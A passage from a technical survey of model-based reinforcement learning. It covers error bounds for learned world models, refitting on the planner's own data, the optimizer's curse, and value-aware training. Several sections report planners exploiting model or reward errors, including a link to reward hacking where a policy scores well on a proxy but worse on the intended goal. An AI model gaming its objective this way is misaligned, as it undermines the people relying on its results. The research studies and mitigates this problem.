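Few developers of large world models can supply these quantities. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that Kearns and Singh's bound holds for all policies but can be computed only when the states fit in a table. *Memphis* (2026) applies the lemma to a simulated world of messages, payments and deliveries for testing AI agents, treating the history so far as the state. The paper does not estimate the one-step errors, so it states that the bound gives no numerical guarantee.

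Even a small departure from a tested policy can loosen the bound considerably, because a single deviation can take the agent into unfamiliar states for the rest of the episode. Zhu and colleagues consider a new policy whose action probabilities differ from the tested policy's by at most δ, in total variation, in every state. For 50 steps with rewards of up to 1 per step, this difference adds as much as 22,100δ to the bound when δ is small. A policy that deviates once in 1,000 steps could therefore add 22 points to the bound, when the maximum total reward is 50.

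Some guarantees avoid the problem by letting the agent decide what data to collect. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) compares planning with imitation for robots that face many tasks. In one of its settings, the bound on a planner's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/(κ√K), where K is the number of training episodes and κ measures how well some exploration policy can cover the least-explored direction in the feature space of states and actions. If κ is halved, the robot needs four times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

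### Refitting the model on the planner's own states

Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied what a developer can guarantee when no model in the chosen family matches the system, as when an engineer fits the motor model P1 to the plant P2 with its neglected lags. They began with the common practice of fitting a model once and then planning with it. If e is the average total variation error on the training data, and the planner solves its problem on the model perfectly, then

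regret ≤ (c_chosen + c_best) · γR·e/(1 − γ)²

where c_chosen and c_best are the coverage factors of the chosen policy and the best one. They proved that this bound is tight too. No method can avoid c_best, since an agent cannot hope to match a policy that spends its time where the data are sparse. But c_chosen depends on a policy that nobody knows before fitting the model. It can be very large, because a model that underestimates the cost of a rarely visited region encourages the planner to go there.

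Their remedy extends DAgger (dataset aggregation), a method first developed for imitating experts. In each round, the developer collects half of the new data by running the current policy on the real system and half from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's demonstrations with added noise. The developer then refits the model to all the data collected so far and plans again. In the new bound, 2c_best replaces c_chosen + c_best, and e becomes the lowest error that any model in the family can achieve on the combined data, plus a term that approaches zero as the rounds continue.

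So either one of the rounds produces a good policy, or no model in the family fits the combined data and the developer learns that a better family is necessary. A single fit, however, can have low training error and still produce a bad policy.

Ross and Bagnell tested the method on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. One task was to hover despite random forces and a one-step delay that the linear model could not represent. The policy hovered well for only one of the three exploration distributions when the model was fitted once, but for all three when it was refitted. With refitting, the policy also eventually beat a controller designed from the true equations linearised around the hover state. An older method that used the expert only in the first round improved at first and then stalled, because data from the agent's own flights eventually outweighed the exploration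 data.

The procedure resembles the cycle of refitting and redesign that process engineers adopted in the 1990s, but it keeps all the old data and continues to explore. The main danger in both is that the real system has to run every intermediate policy. The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence, or one picked from it at random. It does not limit the damage an early policy might do, though a crash is harmless if the helicopter is simulated.

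### Distances that recognise near misses

Total variation is awkward to use for physical systems because a developer can't calculate it from samples, since each visit to a state yields one outcome, not the distribution. Ross and Bagnell therefore also state their results in terms of Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which the model's average log loss exceeds that of a perfect model. Total variation is at most the square root of half this divergence, so guaranteeing a total variation of at most 0.01 requires an excess log loss of at most 0.0002.

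Total variation distance also ignores how far off a prediction is. If a robot arm always stops at one point and the model predicts a point a millimetre away, the two distributions do not overlap and their total variation distance is 1. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, which here is one millimetre. If the predicted value V̂ changes by at most L per millimetre, the identity limits each step's contribution to the error to L times the Wasserstein distance. With 50 steps, an error of one millimetre per step and L = 0.02, the predicted total is wrong by at most 1 point out of 50, whereas the total variation bound would allow any error.

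The condition on V̂ is called Lipschitz continuity, and it fails wherever a tiny displacement has large consequences. For example, moving a cup from one millimetre inside the edge of a table to one millimetre outside it makes the cup fall.

Errors also accumulate differently when the model's own output is its next input. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a discounted bound for deterministic systems. It assumes that the real next state changes by at most L_f per unit of change in state or action, and the policy's action by at most L_π per unit of change in state. A displacement can then grow by a factor of at most L_f(1 + L_π) per step, because the policy responds to the displaced state. The bound exists only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is less than 1.

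This condition does not account for the main purpose of feedback, which is to counteract displacements. Consider a system whose next state is 1.1 times the current one plus the action, so any displacement from zero grows if no action is taken. Under the policy "action = −0.6 × state", the displacement halves at each step. Here L_f is 1.1 and L_π is 0.6, so the formula allows a displacement to grow by 76 per cent per step and gives no bound for γ = 0.99. The constants measure how strongly the policy reacts, but not whether the reaction opposes the displacement. The ν-gap and the stability margin b account for this, but only for linear systems.

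### Actions that someone chose for hidden reasons

Good coverage does not help if the people who chose the recorded actions knew something the recordings leave out. Suppose a furnace makes an unrecorded warning noise on one shift in ten. Opening a relief valve cuts the risk of a shutdown from 90 to 30 per cent on noisy shifts and from 3 to 1 per cent on quiet ones. The operators open the valve on 90 per cent of noisy shifts and 10 per cent of quiet ones.

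Half of the recorded shifts with an open valve are therefore noisy. Of all the open-valve shifts, 15.5 per cent end in a shutdown, compared with 4.1 per cent of the closed-valve shifts. A model that learns these two rates predicts the records as well as possible without information about the noise, and it passes any test on held-out records. A planner that uses this model will keep the valve closed, and the furnace will shut down on 11.7 per cent of shifts. Always opening the valve would reduce that to 3.9 per cent.

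The planner needs the probability of a shutdown if it intervenes to open the valve, but the model gives the probability on shifts when operators chose to open it. The P in the value identity is the interventional distribution, whereas passive prediction error compares the model with the observational one. The valve is open in 18 per cent of the records, so coverage is adequate, and more data of the same kind would only narrow the model's uncertainty around the wrong probabilities.

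*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega and colleagues, 2021) examines this problem in agents built from sequence models, the kind of predictor behind large language models. Such an agent may treat its own action as evidence about the hidden cause. In the furnace example, after opening the valve it would raise its estimated chance of a noisy shift from 10 to 50 per cent. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion and show that the agent has to treat the actions it generates as interventions. The problem does not arise if no hidden factor influences both actions and outcomes, and they expect many practical domains to be largely free of it.

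Data from the agent's own actions do not have this flaw, because an agent that cannot observe the noise cannot respond to it. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, makes the same point about DAgger in imitation learning, where the policy learns the effects of its own interventions. In Ross and Bagnell's version, this applies only to the half of the data that comes from running the current policy. The other half reintroduces the flaw if it consists of demonstrations by an expert who observed more than the agent can.

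### A tiny error that reverses a choice, and a total error that changes nothing

Two constructions by Zhu and colleagues show that total variation error is only loosely related to decision quality. In the first, an agent chooses between two actions that may lead to a prize. One succeeds with probability 1/2. The other succeeds with probability 1/2 − ε/2, but the model predicts 1/2 + ε/2. The planner therefore picks the worse action, even though the total variation error is only ε, which can be arbitrarily small.

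This is consistent with the simulation lemma, which limits how much value a mistake can lose but does not rule out mistakes. With ε = 0.01, the wrong choice lowers the chance of the prize from 50 to 49.5 per cent. That hardly matters if the required chance of success is well below 49.5 per cent, but it violates a requirement of at least 50 per cent.

In the second construction, the next state consists of two binary digits, and the reward depends only on the first. The model predicts the first digit with the correct probabilities, but the second digit is always 0 in reality and always 1 in the model. The real and predicted states therefore never match, and the total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Every policy still has the same value in the model as in reality, because V̂ does not depend on the second digit and (P − P̂)V̂ is therefore zero. This is an extreme version of the grid world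 in which all the noise affected the scenery.

A model can be reliable for one choice and unreliable for another in the same task. Zhu and colleagues add a third action that succeeds with probability 3/4, and lower the success probabilities of the other two to about 1/4. An error of ε in one of the lower probabilities can reverse the ranking of those two actions, but if ε is at most 1/4, it cannot make either look better than the third. Zhu and colleagues therefore accept a proposed change of action only if its predicted advantage is larger than the possible error.

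## Why does a planner seek out its model's mistakes?

A planner searches for plans with high predicted values, and an overestimate raises a plan's predicted value just as real merit does. The planner can therefore favor the model's errors without searching for them. The more plans it compares, the more likely it is that the top plan ranks first because of an error. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner prefers a plan because the model is wrong about it.

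This happens even when the model is right on average about every plan. Suppose three plans are each worth 0, and the model's error on each is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three predictions will still be 0.85 on average. Anyone who acts on the highest of several estimates should therefore expect the result to be somewhat worse than estimated. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

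The disappointment is smaller when the plans' true values are further apart, because errors are then less likely to determine which plan is chosen. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in *Correction to The Optimizer's Curse*, after fixing an error in their original simulation. With two plans and errors of the same size as above, the expected disappointment is 0.56 if the plans are equally good, 0.21 if their true values differ by 2, and 0.06 if they differ by 3.

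The 2006 paper and a similar one from a year later both used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). This method estimates how much the true values vary between options and pulls each prediction towards their average, more strongly if the prediction is less reliable. Suppose true values vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1. If the model predicts 8 for a familiar plan, with an error of about 0.5, the adjusted value is 7.4. If it predicts 9 for an unfamiliar plan, with an error of about 2, the adjusted value is only 5.8, so the planner picks the familiar plan. If all the errors are equally large, the adjustment doesn't change the ranking, so the planner picks the same plan as before but with a more realistic estimate of its value.

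### How the error grows with the number of plans

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu et al., 2026) applies this reasoning to robots that plan from camera images. Their planners look for actions whose predicted final image is closest to an image of the goal. The distance between the two images is the plan's predicted cost, which equals its real cost r plus an error ε.

Let r* and ε* belong to the candidate with the lowest real cost, and r and ε to the candidate that the planner chooses. The chosen plan has the lowest predicted cost, so r + ε ≤ r* + ε*, and therefore

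r − r* ≤ ε* − ε

The regret is at most the difference between two errors, and that difference cannot exceed the gap between the highest and lowest errors among the N candidates. Suppose the errors have a mean of zero and are no more prone to extremes than a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The highest error then averages at most σ√(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm, and the lowest averages no less than minus that amount. This gives

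expected regret ≤ 2σ√(2 log N)

If N candidate plans are equally good and their predicted values have independent Gaussian errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the chosen plan looks better than it is by an average of about σ√(2 log N) when N is large. The formula gives 2.1σ for 10 candidates and 3.4σ for 300, while the exact averages are about 1.5σ and 2.9σ. There is no regret in this case, because no better plan was available. Regret arises when the plans differ in value and the errors are large enough to hide the difference.

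An error that all candidate plans share shifts every plan's score equally, so it doesn't affect which plan the planner chooses. σ therefore measures only the part of the error that varies between candidates. In one set of recorded plans, Jia and colleagues found that about half of the squared error was common to all plans for the same task.

Both formulas also assume that the errors are unrelated to the real costs and that the candidates were chosen without regard to the errors. The cross-entropy method, which these planners use to search, violates the second assumption. It draws 300 random action sequences, keeps the 10 with the lowest predicted cost, draws the next 300 around those, and repeats. After the first round, it draws more samples where the model's predicted costs are too low. Jia and colleagues therefore treat the formulas as hypotheses about real planners and test them experimentally.

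Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, work out the worst case when an engineer knows only the spread σ of the errors across N plans. The planner can overrate its top-ranked plan, relative to the average plan, by as much as σ√(N − 1). For 256 plans this is about 16σ, compared with 3.3σ from the formula for independent errors. The worst case occurs when the error is concentrated on a single plan, which the planner then selects.

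### More search, better predictions, same results

Jia and colleagues tested two world models on Metaworld, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm. They built 112 short tasks from recordings, so each had a known solution. For one of the models, DINO-WM, they compared real and predicted costs for plans the planner had chosen and for plans it had not.

| Plan | Median real cost minus predicted cost |
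|---|---|
| Known solution | −0.58 |
| Recorded demonstration most similar to the task | −0.23 |
| Demonstration with the lowest predicted cost, out of 100 | −0.14 |
| Best candidate found by the cross-entropy method | +0.29 |

The model's predictions made the known solution look worse than it was and the plan that the search found look better than it was. The cost measure itself was sound. For a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one failed plan, the cost computed from the real final image was lower for the successful plan 94 per cent of the time. When the cost was computed from the predicted image, this fell to 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

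A search with four times as many samples lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks with either model, but it lowered the real cost on only 48 tasks with one model and 53 with the other. But on PushT, where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, the larger search with DINO-WM raised successes from 62 to 70 out of 96, because most failures had occurred when the search missed a good plan that the model would have ranked first. Storing the model's numbers at lower precision made its predictions worse, and most failures on PushT then also came from overrated plans. More search therefore helps when the model's errors are small compared with the real differences between plans.

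### Is any imperfect model safe from exploitation?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in reality. Only the order of the values matters, so a model that overestimates every policy by the same amount is not exploitable.

The main theorem covers tasks with discounted rewards and finitely many states and actions. It applies to any set of policies that includes some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless the policies' ranking is exactly the same in the model as in reality, or all the policies have the same value in the model or in reality.

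The proof compares the effects of small changes to a policy. Suppose that raising one action's probability slightly adds 2 points in the model and 1 in reality, while raising another's adds 1 in the model and 2 in reality. Both changes help in the model and in reality. But raising the first probability and lowering the second by the same amount adds 1 point in the model and subtracts 1 in reality. A combination like this exists unless the relative effects of all small changes are the same in the model as in reality. If they are the same throughout the set, then the order of all the policies by value is also the same.

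Restricting the planner to good policies does not help. The theorem still applies to the set of all policies whose value is close to the best, and to the set of nearly deterministic policies. It doesn't apply to a planner that chooses from a fixed, finite list. It also doesn't establish how large the reversal is, or whether a particular planner will encounter it.

The definition adapts one that Skalse and colleagues proposed in 2022 for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a proxy for the intended reward but worse on the intended reward itself. Here, the disagreement over which policy is better comes from two predictions of what actions cause, rather than from two reward functions. Any case of exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking by keeping the real world as it is and inventing a reward for whatever the worse policy does more often than the better one.

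The converse does not hold. Suppose one reward is given for pressing a red button and another for pressing a blue one, whatever the state. An agent can hack either reward, but errors in predicting what the buttons cause cannot reverse a ranking, because the next state does not affect the reward.

The analogy with rewards also fails for finite sets of policies. Except in degenerate cases, there is always an imperfect proxy reward that cannot be hacked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that world models have no such guarantee. Its counterexample is a task with two states and three policies, and it is harmless because every possible model ranks those policies correctly, so no imperfect ranking exists.

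### A horizon that rules out large reversals

A reversal matters little if the two policies have almost the same value. The paper therefore also defines a relaxed version, in which a model counts as ε-exploitable only if reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let γ be the discount factor, and let δ be the model's largest one-step error in total variation. The safe horizon is

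H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most H, the model is not ε-exploitable on any set of policies.

| Largest one-step error δ | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 | 37 |
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 33 | 106 |
| 0.0001 | 32 | 101 | 322 |

With a one-step error of 0.01, for example, a planner can use an effective horizon of 11 steps, in which it can earn at most 11 points, and its model will never rate one plan more than 1 point above another that is actually more than 1 point better. More simply, it is enough to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), where δ is the one-step error and ε is the margin, here 1 point. By this rule, planning twice as far ahead requires a model with a quarter of the error.

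The proof uses the tight form of the simulation lemma, which limits the model's error on the value of any policy to some amount B. If one policy were better by more than ε in the model and the other were better by more than ε in reality, the model's errors on the two policies would add up to more than 2ε, which is impossible when B is at most ε. Any longer horizon can allow such a reversal. Suppose a machine has two levers, one harmless and one that breaks the machine with probability δ = 0.01 at each step, and the model swaps them. At an effective horizon of 11, the harmless lever earns 11 points and the other earns 10, while the model reverses these values. At any longer horizon, the reversal exceeds 1 point.

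The relaxed definition excludes only confident mistakes. A model that meets it can still predict that two policies are almost equal when one is much better, and a planner that always picks the policy with the highest prediction may then choose the worse one. The bound B limits that loss to 2ε. A planner that keeps its current policy unless the predicted gain exceeds ε can lose at most ε by switching.

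*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes small, rare reversals as unlikely to cause meaningful safety problems. Whether that is true depends on what a point of reward represents. If the reward depends only on crashes, and each crash subtracts 1 point, a reversal of 0.01 means about one more crash in every 100 episodes, which many operators would not accept.

The larger difficulty is that δ is a worst case over every state and action. When a model predicts positions, a tiny displacement can raise δ to 1, which shrinks the safe horizon to 1 + ε steps. The theorem explains why errors do more harm over long horizons, but we cannot use it to certify most models that predict images or positions.

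### Planners that exploited their models

Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, trained a neural network to improve plans step by step, using a frozen world model to predict the results. In one task, a simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it to a goal position. When they inspected the failures, they found that the world model predicted successful grasps where the gripper had missed, with the imagined cube attached to the arm. A better search could not have corrected this, since the model already predicted that the plans would succeed.

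Sommer and Schilling ran the trained planner, collected its rollouts, including the failures, and retrained first the world model and then the planner. The success rate rose from 92.7 to 95.0 per cent with one world model and from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent with another. Doing nothing succeeds in 56 per cent of these tasks, so they also report the share of the remaining 44 points that each planner gained, which rose from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent. False grasps became much rarer with the first model, but they say that retraining reduced exploitation of model errors without eliminating it.

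A planner can exploit errors in a learned reward even when it predicts what happens next correctly. Bakshi and Bose gave their planners an exact simulator and learned only the reward, from people's judgements about which of two recordings was better. The planner starts from a policy that imitates demonstrations, draws 256 noisy variations of its plan, and averages them, giving more weight to those that score higher. A temperature setting controls how strongly the highest-scoring variations dominate the average.

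One task was to open a drawer. The imitating policy opened it in all 10 runs and earned 898 points on average. With a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons, a gentle search opened it in all 20 runs and earned 851. A hard search with the same scorer never opened it and earned 216, 76 per cent less than the imitating policy. In recorded episodes, the arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. A hard search earned 1,090 when it used the true reward instead of the scorer, so the search method did not cause the failure.

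This scorer had agreed with 97 per cent of the human judgements held back for testing. The test missed the problem because it left out pairs the person had marked as too close to call, which made up 55 of the 300, but a planner has to choose between plans that are nearly alike. When Bakshi and Bose supplied the true order for all 300 pairs, a hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Another scorer was 88 per cent accurate on held-out pairs, but its scores for the planner's own candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. Search can still help with a learned scorer, as in a window-opening task where it improved the result however many labels the scorer had.

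In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, Younger (2026) found no evidence that a planner exploits errors more when it follows the model's gradients than when it samples at random, even though the gradients point directly towards higher predictions. The task was to steer a simulated robot to a series of goals without entering hazards, using a model trained only on recorded data. Younger's planner takes a plan from a small random search and improves it with gradients. The comparison planners used random search alone, with up to about 230 times as many samples.

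For each plan the robot carried out, Younger subtracted the actual return from the return the model had predicted. The predictions were about 2 points too high for all the planners, and at the longest horizon the gradient-based planner's overestimate was within 0.05 points of the sampling planners'. Younger attributes the overestimates to how the model's estimate of long-term value was trained, which favours the better outcomes in the data. However, when the gradient-based planner started from its own previous plan instead of a sampled one, it had the largest overestimate of any planner at the two longer horizons.

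The result compares search methods, so it doesn't rule out that all of them exploited the model equally. It also provides little evidence about exploitation just before an accident, because an episode ended as soon as the robot entered a hazard and the comparison used only steps that came at least 299 steps before the end. About two thirds of the violations occurred in the first 300 steps, so most failed episodes contributed almost nothing to the measurement.

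### What the remedies give up

Short rollouts leave fewer steps for errors to build up, but the planner ignores anything after the last predicted step. Bakshi and Bose saw this with a simulated one-legged hopper, even with an exact simulator and the true reward. The planner planned 20 steps ahead, and searching harder reduced the return from 575 to 396 because the hopper fell over after those 20 steps. In Younger's experiments, every planner was safer with a longer horizon, although each horizon used a separately trained model. Designers often add a learned estimate of the value beyond the last step, but the planner can exploit errors in that estimate too.

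A pessimistic planner subtracts a penalty from each predicted value according to how uncertain the model is. Suppose the penalty u is at least as large as the model's error for every policy. The penalised value is then never higher than the real one. Since the planner picks the policy with the highest penalised value,

J(chosen) ≥ Ĵ(chosen) − u(chosen) ≥ Ĵ(best) − u(best) ≥ J(best) − 2u(best)

The regret is therefore at most twice the penalty on the best policy. Errors on all the other policies, which cause the optimizer's curse, do not affect the bound. But the planner also rejects good plans that the model has little data on. For example, it prefers a familiar plan with a predicted value of 8 and a penalty of 0.5 to a new plan with a predicted value of 9 and a penalty of 3, even if the new plan really is worth 9.

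The guarantee fails if the penalties are too small, which is common. Developers usually train several models on the same data and use their disagreement as the penalty, but models that learn from the same data can make the same mistakes. Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among five scorers understated the spread of the error by a factor of up to 2.8. Subtracting this disagreement raised the hard search's return on the drawer from 504 to 801 with computer-generated labels, but with human labels the drawer still opened in only 1 of 10 runs.

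A rule that limits how far the search may move from the imitating policy worked better. The limit depends on how well the scorer ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. When the true returns supplied the correct order, the planner kept 86 to 94 per cent of the imitating policy's return on two tasks where a hard search did badly, but it gained less than a hard search on the window task, where search helps. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the pairs instead, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs, since that person's rankings cannot reveal a bias that the scorer learned from the same person's labels.

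A planner can also stay near the data by not using the model to choose actions. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved the 30 most similar demonstration segments for each task. Using a model to choose among them solved 84 or 87 tasks, depending on the model, while averaging the 30 action sequences without a model solved 127. Averaging depends on having many relevant demonstrations and knowing where the hand should end up. Without the hand's goal position, it solved only 13 tasks. Averaging also fails when a task requires precision. In a task that involved passing through a door in a wall, the demonstrations reached the door at different times, and their average succeeded in 3 of 64 attempts. A search that started from the same kind of demonstrations and then used the model succeeded in 59.

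Retraining the model on the planner's own behaviour corrects the errors that the planner has found, and it was the most effective remedy that Bakshi and Bose tried. They kept the number of labelled pairs at 500 but took half of them from episodes of the planner acting, which raised the hard search's return on the drawer from 504 to 834. Adding the penalty for disagreement raised it to 975, higher than the imitating policy's return. However, this remedy requires letting the planner fail, and the retrained model may contain new errors for the next search to exploit.

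Drivers cannot collect such failures on public roads. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, argue that short rollouts and penalties for uncertainty rule out any improvement beyond the recorded data, so they widen the data instead. They use partly trained driving agents and scripted disturbances to cause mistakes in a simulator, and let the mistakes run to their consequences. An expert driving agent labels every state with the action it would have taken and its estimate of the state's value. The planner then scores possible manoeuvres by predicted return minus a limited penalty for collision risk, and the model continues to learn from the planner's driving.

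In the CARLA driving simulator, SAFER completed an average of 95 per cent of its routes, the highest among the methods compared. It also earned the highest reward in a second simulator, MetaDrive, with 53.4 points per episode in regular traffic and 49.0 in traffic designed to provoke accidents. However, CARLA gave the planner an exact bird's-eye view, which a car with cameras would not have. The staged failures also include only mistakes whose consequences the simulator can reproduce, so a planner on a real road could still exploit the model wherever the simulator is wrong.

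## Can a model be trained only on what matters for decisions?

Besides changing the planner or the data, developers can change the loss, the score that training minimises, so that it counts only errors that affect value. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) reviews 46 papers on this idea. Some methods give more weight to data that resemble the current policy's behaviour. Others train the model to predict values, or train the model and the policy together on one objective.

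### Scoring a model by the values it predicts

The identity behind the simulation lemma contains the term (P − P̂)V̂, the model's error in the average value of the next state. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski turned this term into a training loss in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017). A model can confuse two next states that have the same value without increasing this loss.

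The true value function V is unknown during training, so they use the worst case over a set F of value functions that the planner might use:

loss = average over recorded states and actions of [largest |(P − P̂)V|² for any V in F]

The choice of F determines what the model has to learn. If F contains only constant functions, every model has zero loss. If F contains every function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, the worst-case difference equals the Wasserstein distance. If the values are bounded, a model with a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from reality also has a small value-aware loss, but the reverse need not hold.

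The worst case is hard to compute. Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, avoids it by following the steps of value iteration, a planning method that improves an estimate V of the value function in repeated passes. Each pass needs only one thing from the model, the average of the current V at the next state:

1. The agent records some transitions.
2. The developer fits the model so that its average of the current V matches V at the recorded next states.
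3. The planner uses this model to compute the next V.
4. The cycle repeats with the new V.

Farahmand proved that, for a single pass with n independent samples, the squared error in value exceeds the lowest error in the model family by at most a term proportional to n^(−1/(1+α)), where α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for richer families.

### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which models a planner of this kind can use interchangeably. Their definition relies on the Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the update is

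T_π v(s) = average of [r + γ·v(next state)]

where the average covers the actions that π takes in state s and the states that follow. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if they give the same T_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of models equivalent to reality, and with all policies and all functions, only a perfect model is left. But the set shrinks slowly. In a world with 1,000 states, a model needs 1,000 next-state probabilities for each state and action. These must add up to 1, and each function in 𝒱 adds at most one more equation, so with ten functions the equations leave at least 989 of the probabilities undetermined.

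Proper value equivalence (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) is a weaker condition that requires only that the model give each policy in Π its true value in every state. Many models usually qualify even when Π contains every policy, because errors in the dynamics can cancel out. For example, a model may replace a move that always leads to a state worth 5 with one that is equally likely to lead to a state worth 0 or one worth 10. In a grid of four rooms, one such model frequently moved the agent diagonally, which the real grid does not allow.

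If a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in reality. Leaving out even one policy can break this guarantee. If the missing policy is the only optimal one, the model may undervalue it, and the planner will then choose a worse one.

### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known example of this approach. It encodes the current observation as a list of numbers, called a latent state, and its model predicts how each action changes that state. The model is trained to predict the reward, the value, and the policy that a tree search recommends. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that no loss trains the model to reconstruct an observation, and that the transition between latent states has no explicit target.

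In 2021, Grimm and colleagues assumed smoothness, simplified some details of MuZero, and showed that the squared error in proper value equivalence for the current policy is at most a constant times MuZero's average loss. Reducing the loss therefore limits that error. But the guarantee of optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies, and this bound covers only the current one. When they also trained the model on the values of stored past policies, the median score over 57 Atari games improved slightly.

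### A model that is exact for one reward and wrong for another

Suppose a warehouse robot can deliver a parcel through a corridor or up a ramp. After the trip, four yes-or-no variables describe the state. The table gives the probability of "yes" for each variable on each route, in reality and in two models.

| Variable | Reality: corridor, ramp | Model A: corridor, ramp | Model B: corridor, ramp |
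|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel arrives | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.85, 0.85 |
| Robot hits a worker | 0.2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.2, 0 |
| Lights are on | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Door is open | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the reward is 1 point for each delivered parcel, model A predicts the expected reward exactly, at 0.9 points for the corridor and 0.8 for the ramp, so the planner correctly takes the corridor. Model A never predicts the right state, because it is always wrong about the lights and the door. Model B is far more accurate overall, but its predictions don't show which route delivers more parcels.

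Now suppose the company subtracts 5 points whenever the robot hits a worker. The corridor's true value becomes 0.9 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.1 points, and the ramp's is still 0.8. Model A still predicts 0.9 for the corridor, so the planner takes it and loses 0.9 points compared with the ramp. Model B predicts −0.15 for the corridor and 0.85 for the ramp, so a planner using it now correctly takes the ramp.

The example also illustrates the main argument for value-aware training. A model with limited capacity has to make some errors, and a developer who knows the reward can choose which. Grimm and colleagues proved in 2020 that fitting a model for prediction, by maximum likelihood, can miss a value-equivalent model even when the model family contains one. They then tested models of restricted capacity on three small tasks: moving between four rooms, catching a falling object, and balancing a pole on a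 cart. Planning with value-equivalent models mostly earned more reward than planning with maximum-likelihood models, and the advantage was largest when the capacity limits were strict.

### Grouping states that behave alike

Bisimulation, an older idea, simplifies the state instead of the loss. It groups states that give the same immediate rewards and have the same probabilities of leading to each group. In the warehouse, two states that differ only in the lights would belong to the same group, provided the lights don't affect deliveries directly or indirectly. Bisimulation metrics turn this yes-or-no test into a distance, which developers use to train encoders that place similar states close together.

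Bisimulation requires correct transitions between groups of states, while proper value equivalence allows transition errors that cancel out when values are computed. Both depend on the reward. If the reward includes no penalty for hitting a worker and a collision does not affect later deliveries, bisimulation puts the states with and without a collision in the same group.

### Training the model through the planner

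Developers can also skip the separate value loss and adjust the model according to how well the resulting plans turn out. This requires a planner whose output changes smoothly with the model's parameters, so that training can calculate how to adjust them. Wei and colleagues trace several versions of the idea:

- TreeQN (2018) builds a short look-ahead search into a neural network and trains the whole network to predict values. It beat a standard model-free method on all but one of the Atari games tested, although searching deeper had no visible benefit there.
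- Optimal Model Design (2022) adjusts the model so that the value function computed from it fits real transitions. It outperformed maximum likelihood when the model was small or when the state included distracting variables.
- A differentiable version of the cross-entropy method (2020) adjusts the model to increase the real return of the plans. On two simulated control tasks, it matched Dreamer, a widely used agent with a learned world model, with about a tenth of the data.

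Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the policy to raise the same lower bound on the real return. The policy's reward is the sum of two terms, the logarithm of the usual reward and log(p/q), where p is the real probability of a transition and q is the model's. The second term penalises transitions to which the model assigns too much probability. Since p is unknown, a classifier learns to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones, and its output is used to estimate log(p/q). The bound holds for every model and policy, but only if the classifier is optimal.

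The best model for this bound is optimistic by design. It multiplies the real probability of each outcome by the outcome's return, then rescales the products to add up to 1. If a plan has an even chance of returning 1 or 3, the model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75. Their average return is then 2.5 under the model, although the real average is 2. With the penalty included, the score is exactly log 2, the log of the real average, so the policy's objective is sound. But anyone who looked only at the model's rollouts would think the better outcome was much more likely than it is.

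Joint training can also make a model pessimistic. RAMBO, a 2022 method for learning from fixed recordings, fits the model to the data while lowering the value it predicts for the current policy. The model then stays close to the data where there are recordings and predicts bad outcomes elsewhere. Wei and colleagues report that RAMBO performed best overall among the methods compared on four simulated locomotion tasks.

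### The value function is wrong at first

A value-aware loss requires a value function, but the agent usually learns that function using the model. Control engineers faced the same circularity in identification for control, where the right filter for the data depended on the model they had yet to fit. Early in training, the estimated value function may be nearly constant, in which case almost any model has a loss close to zero. This can last a long time if rewards are rare.

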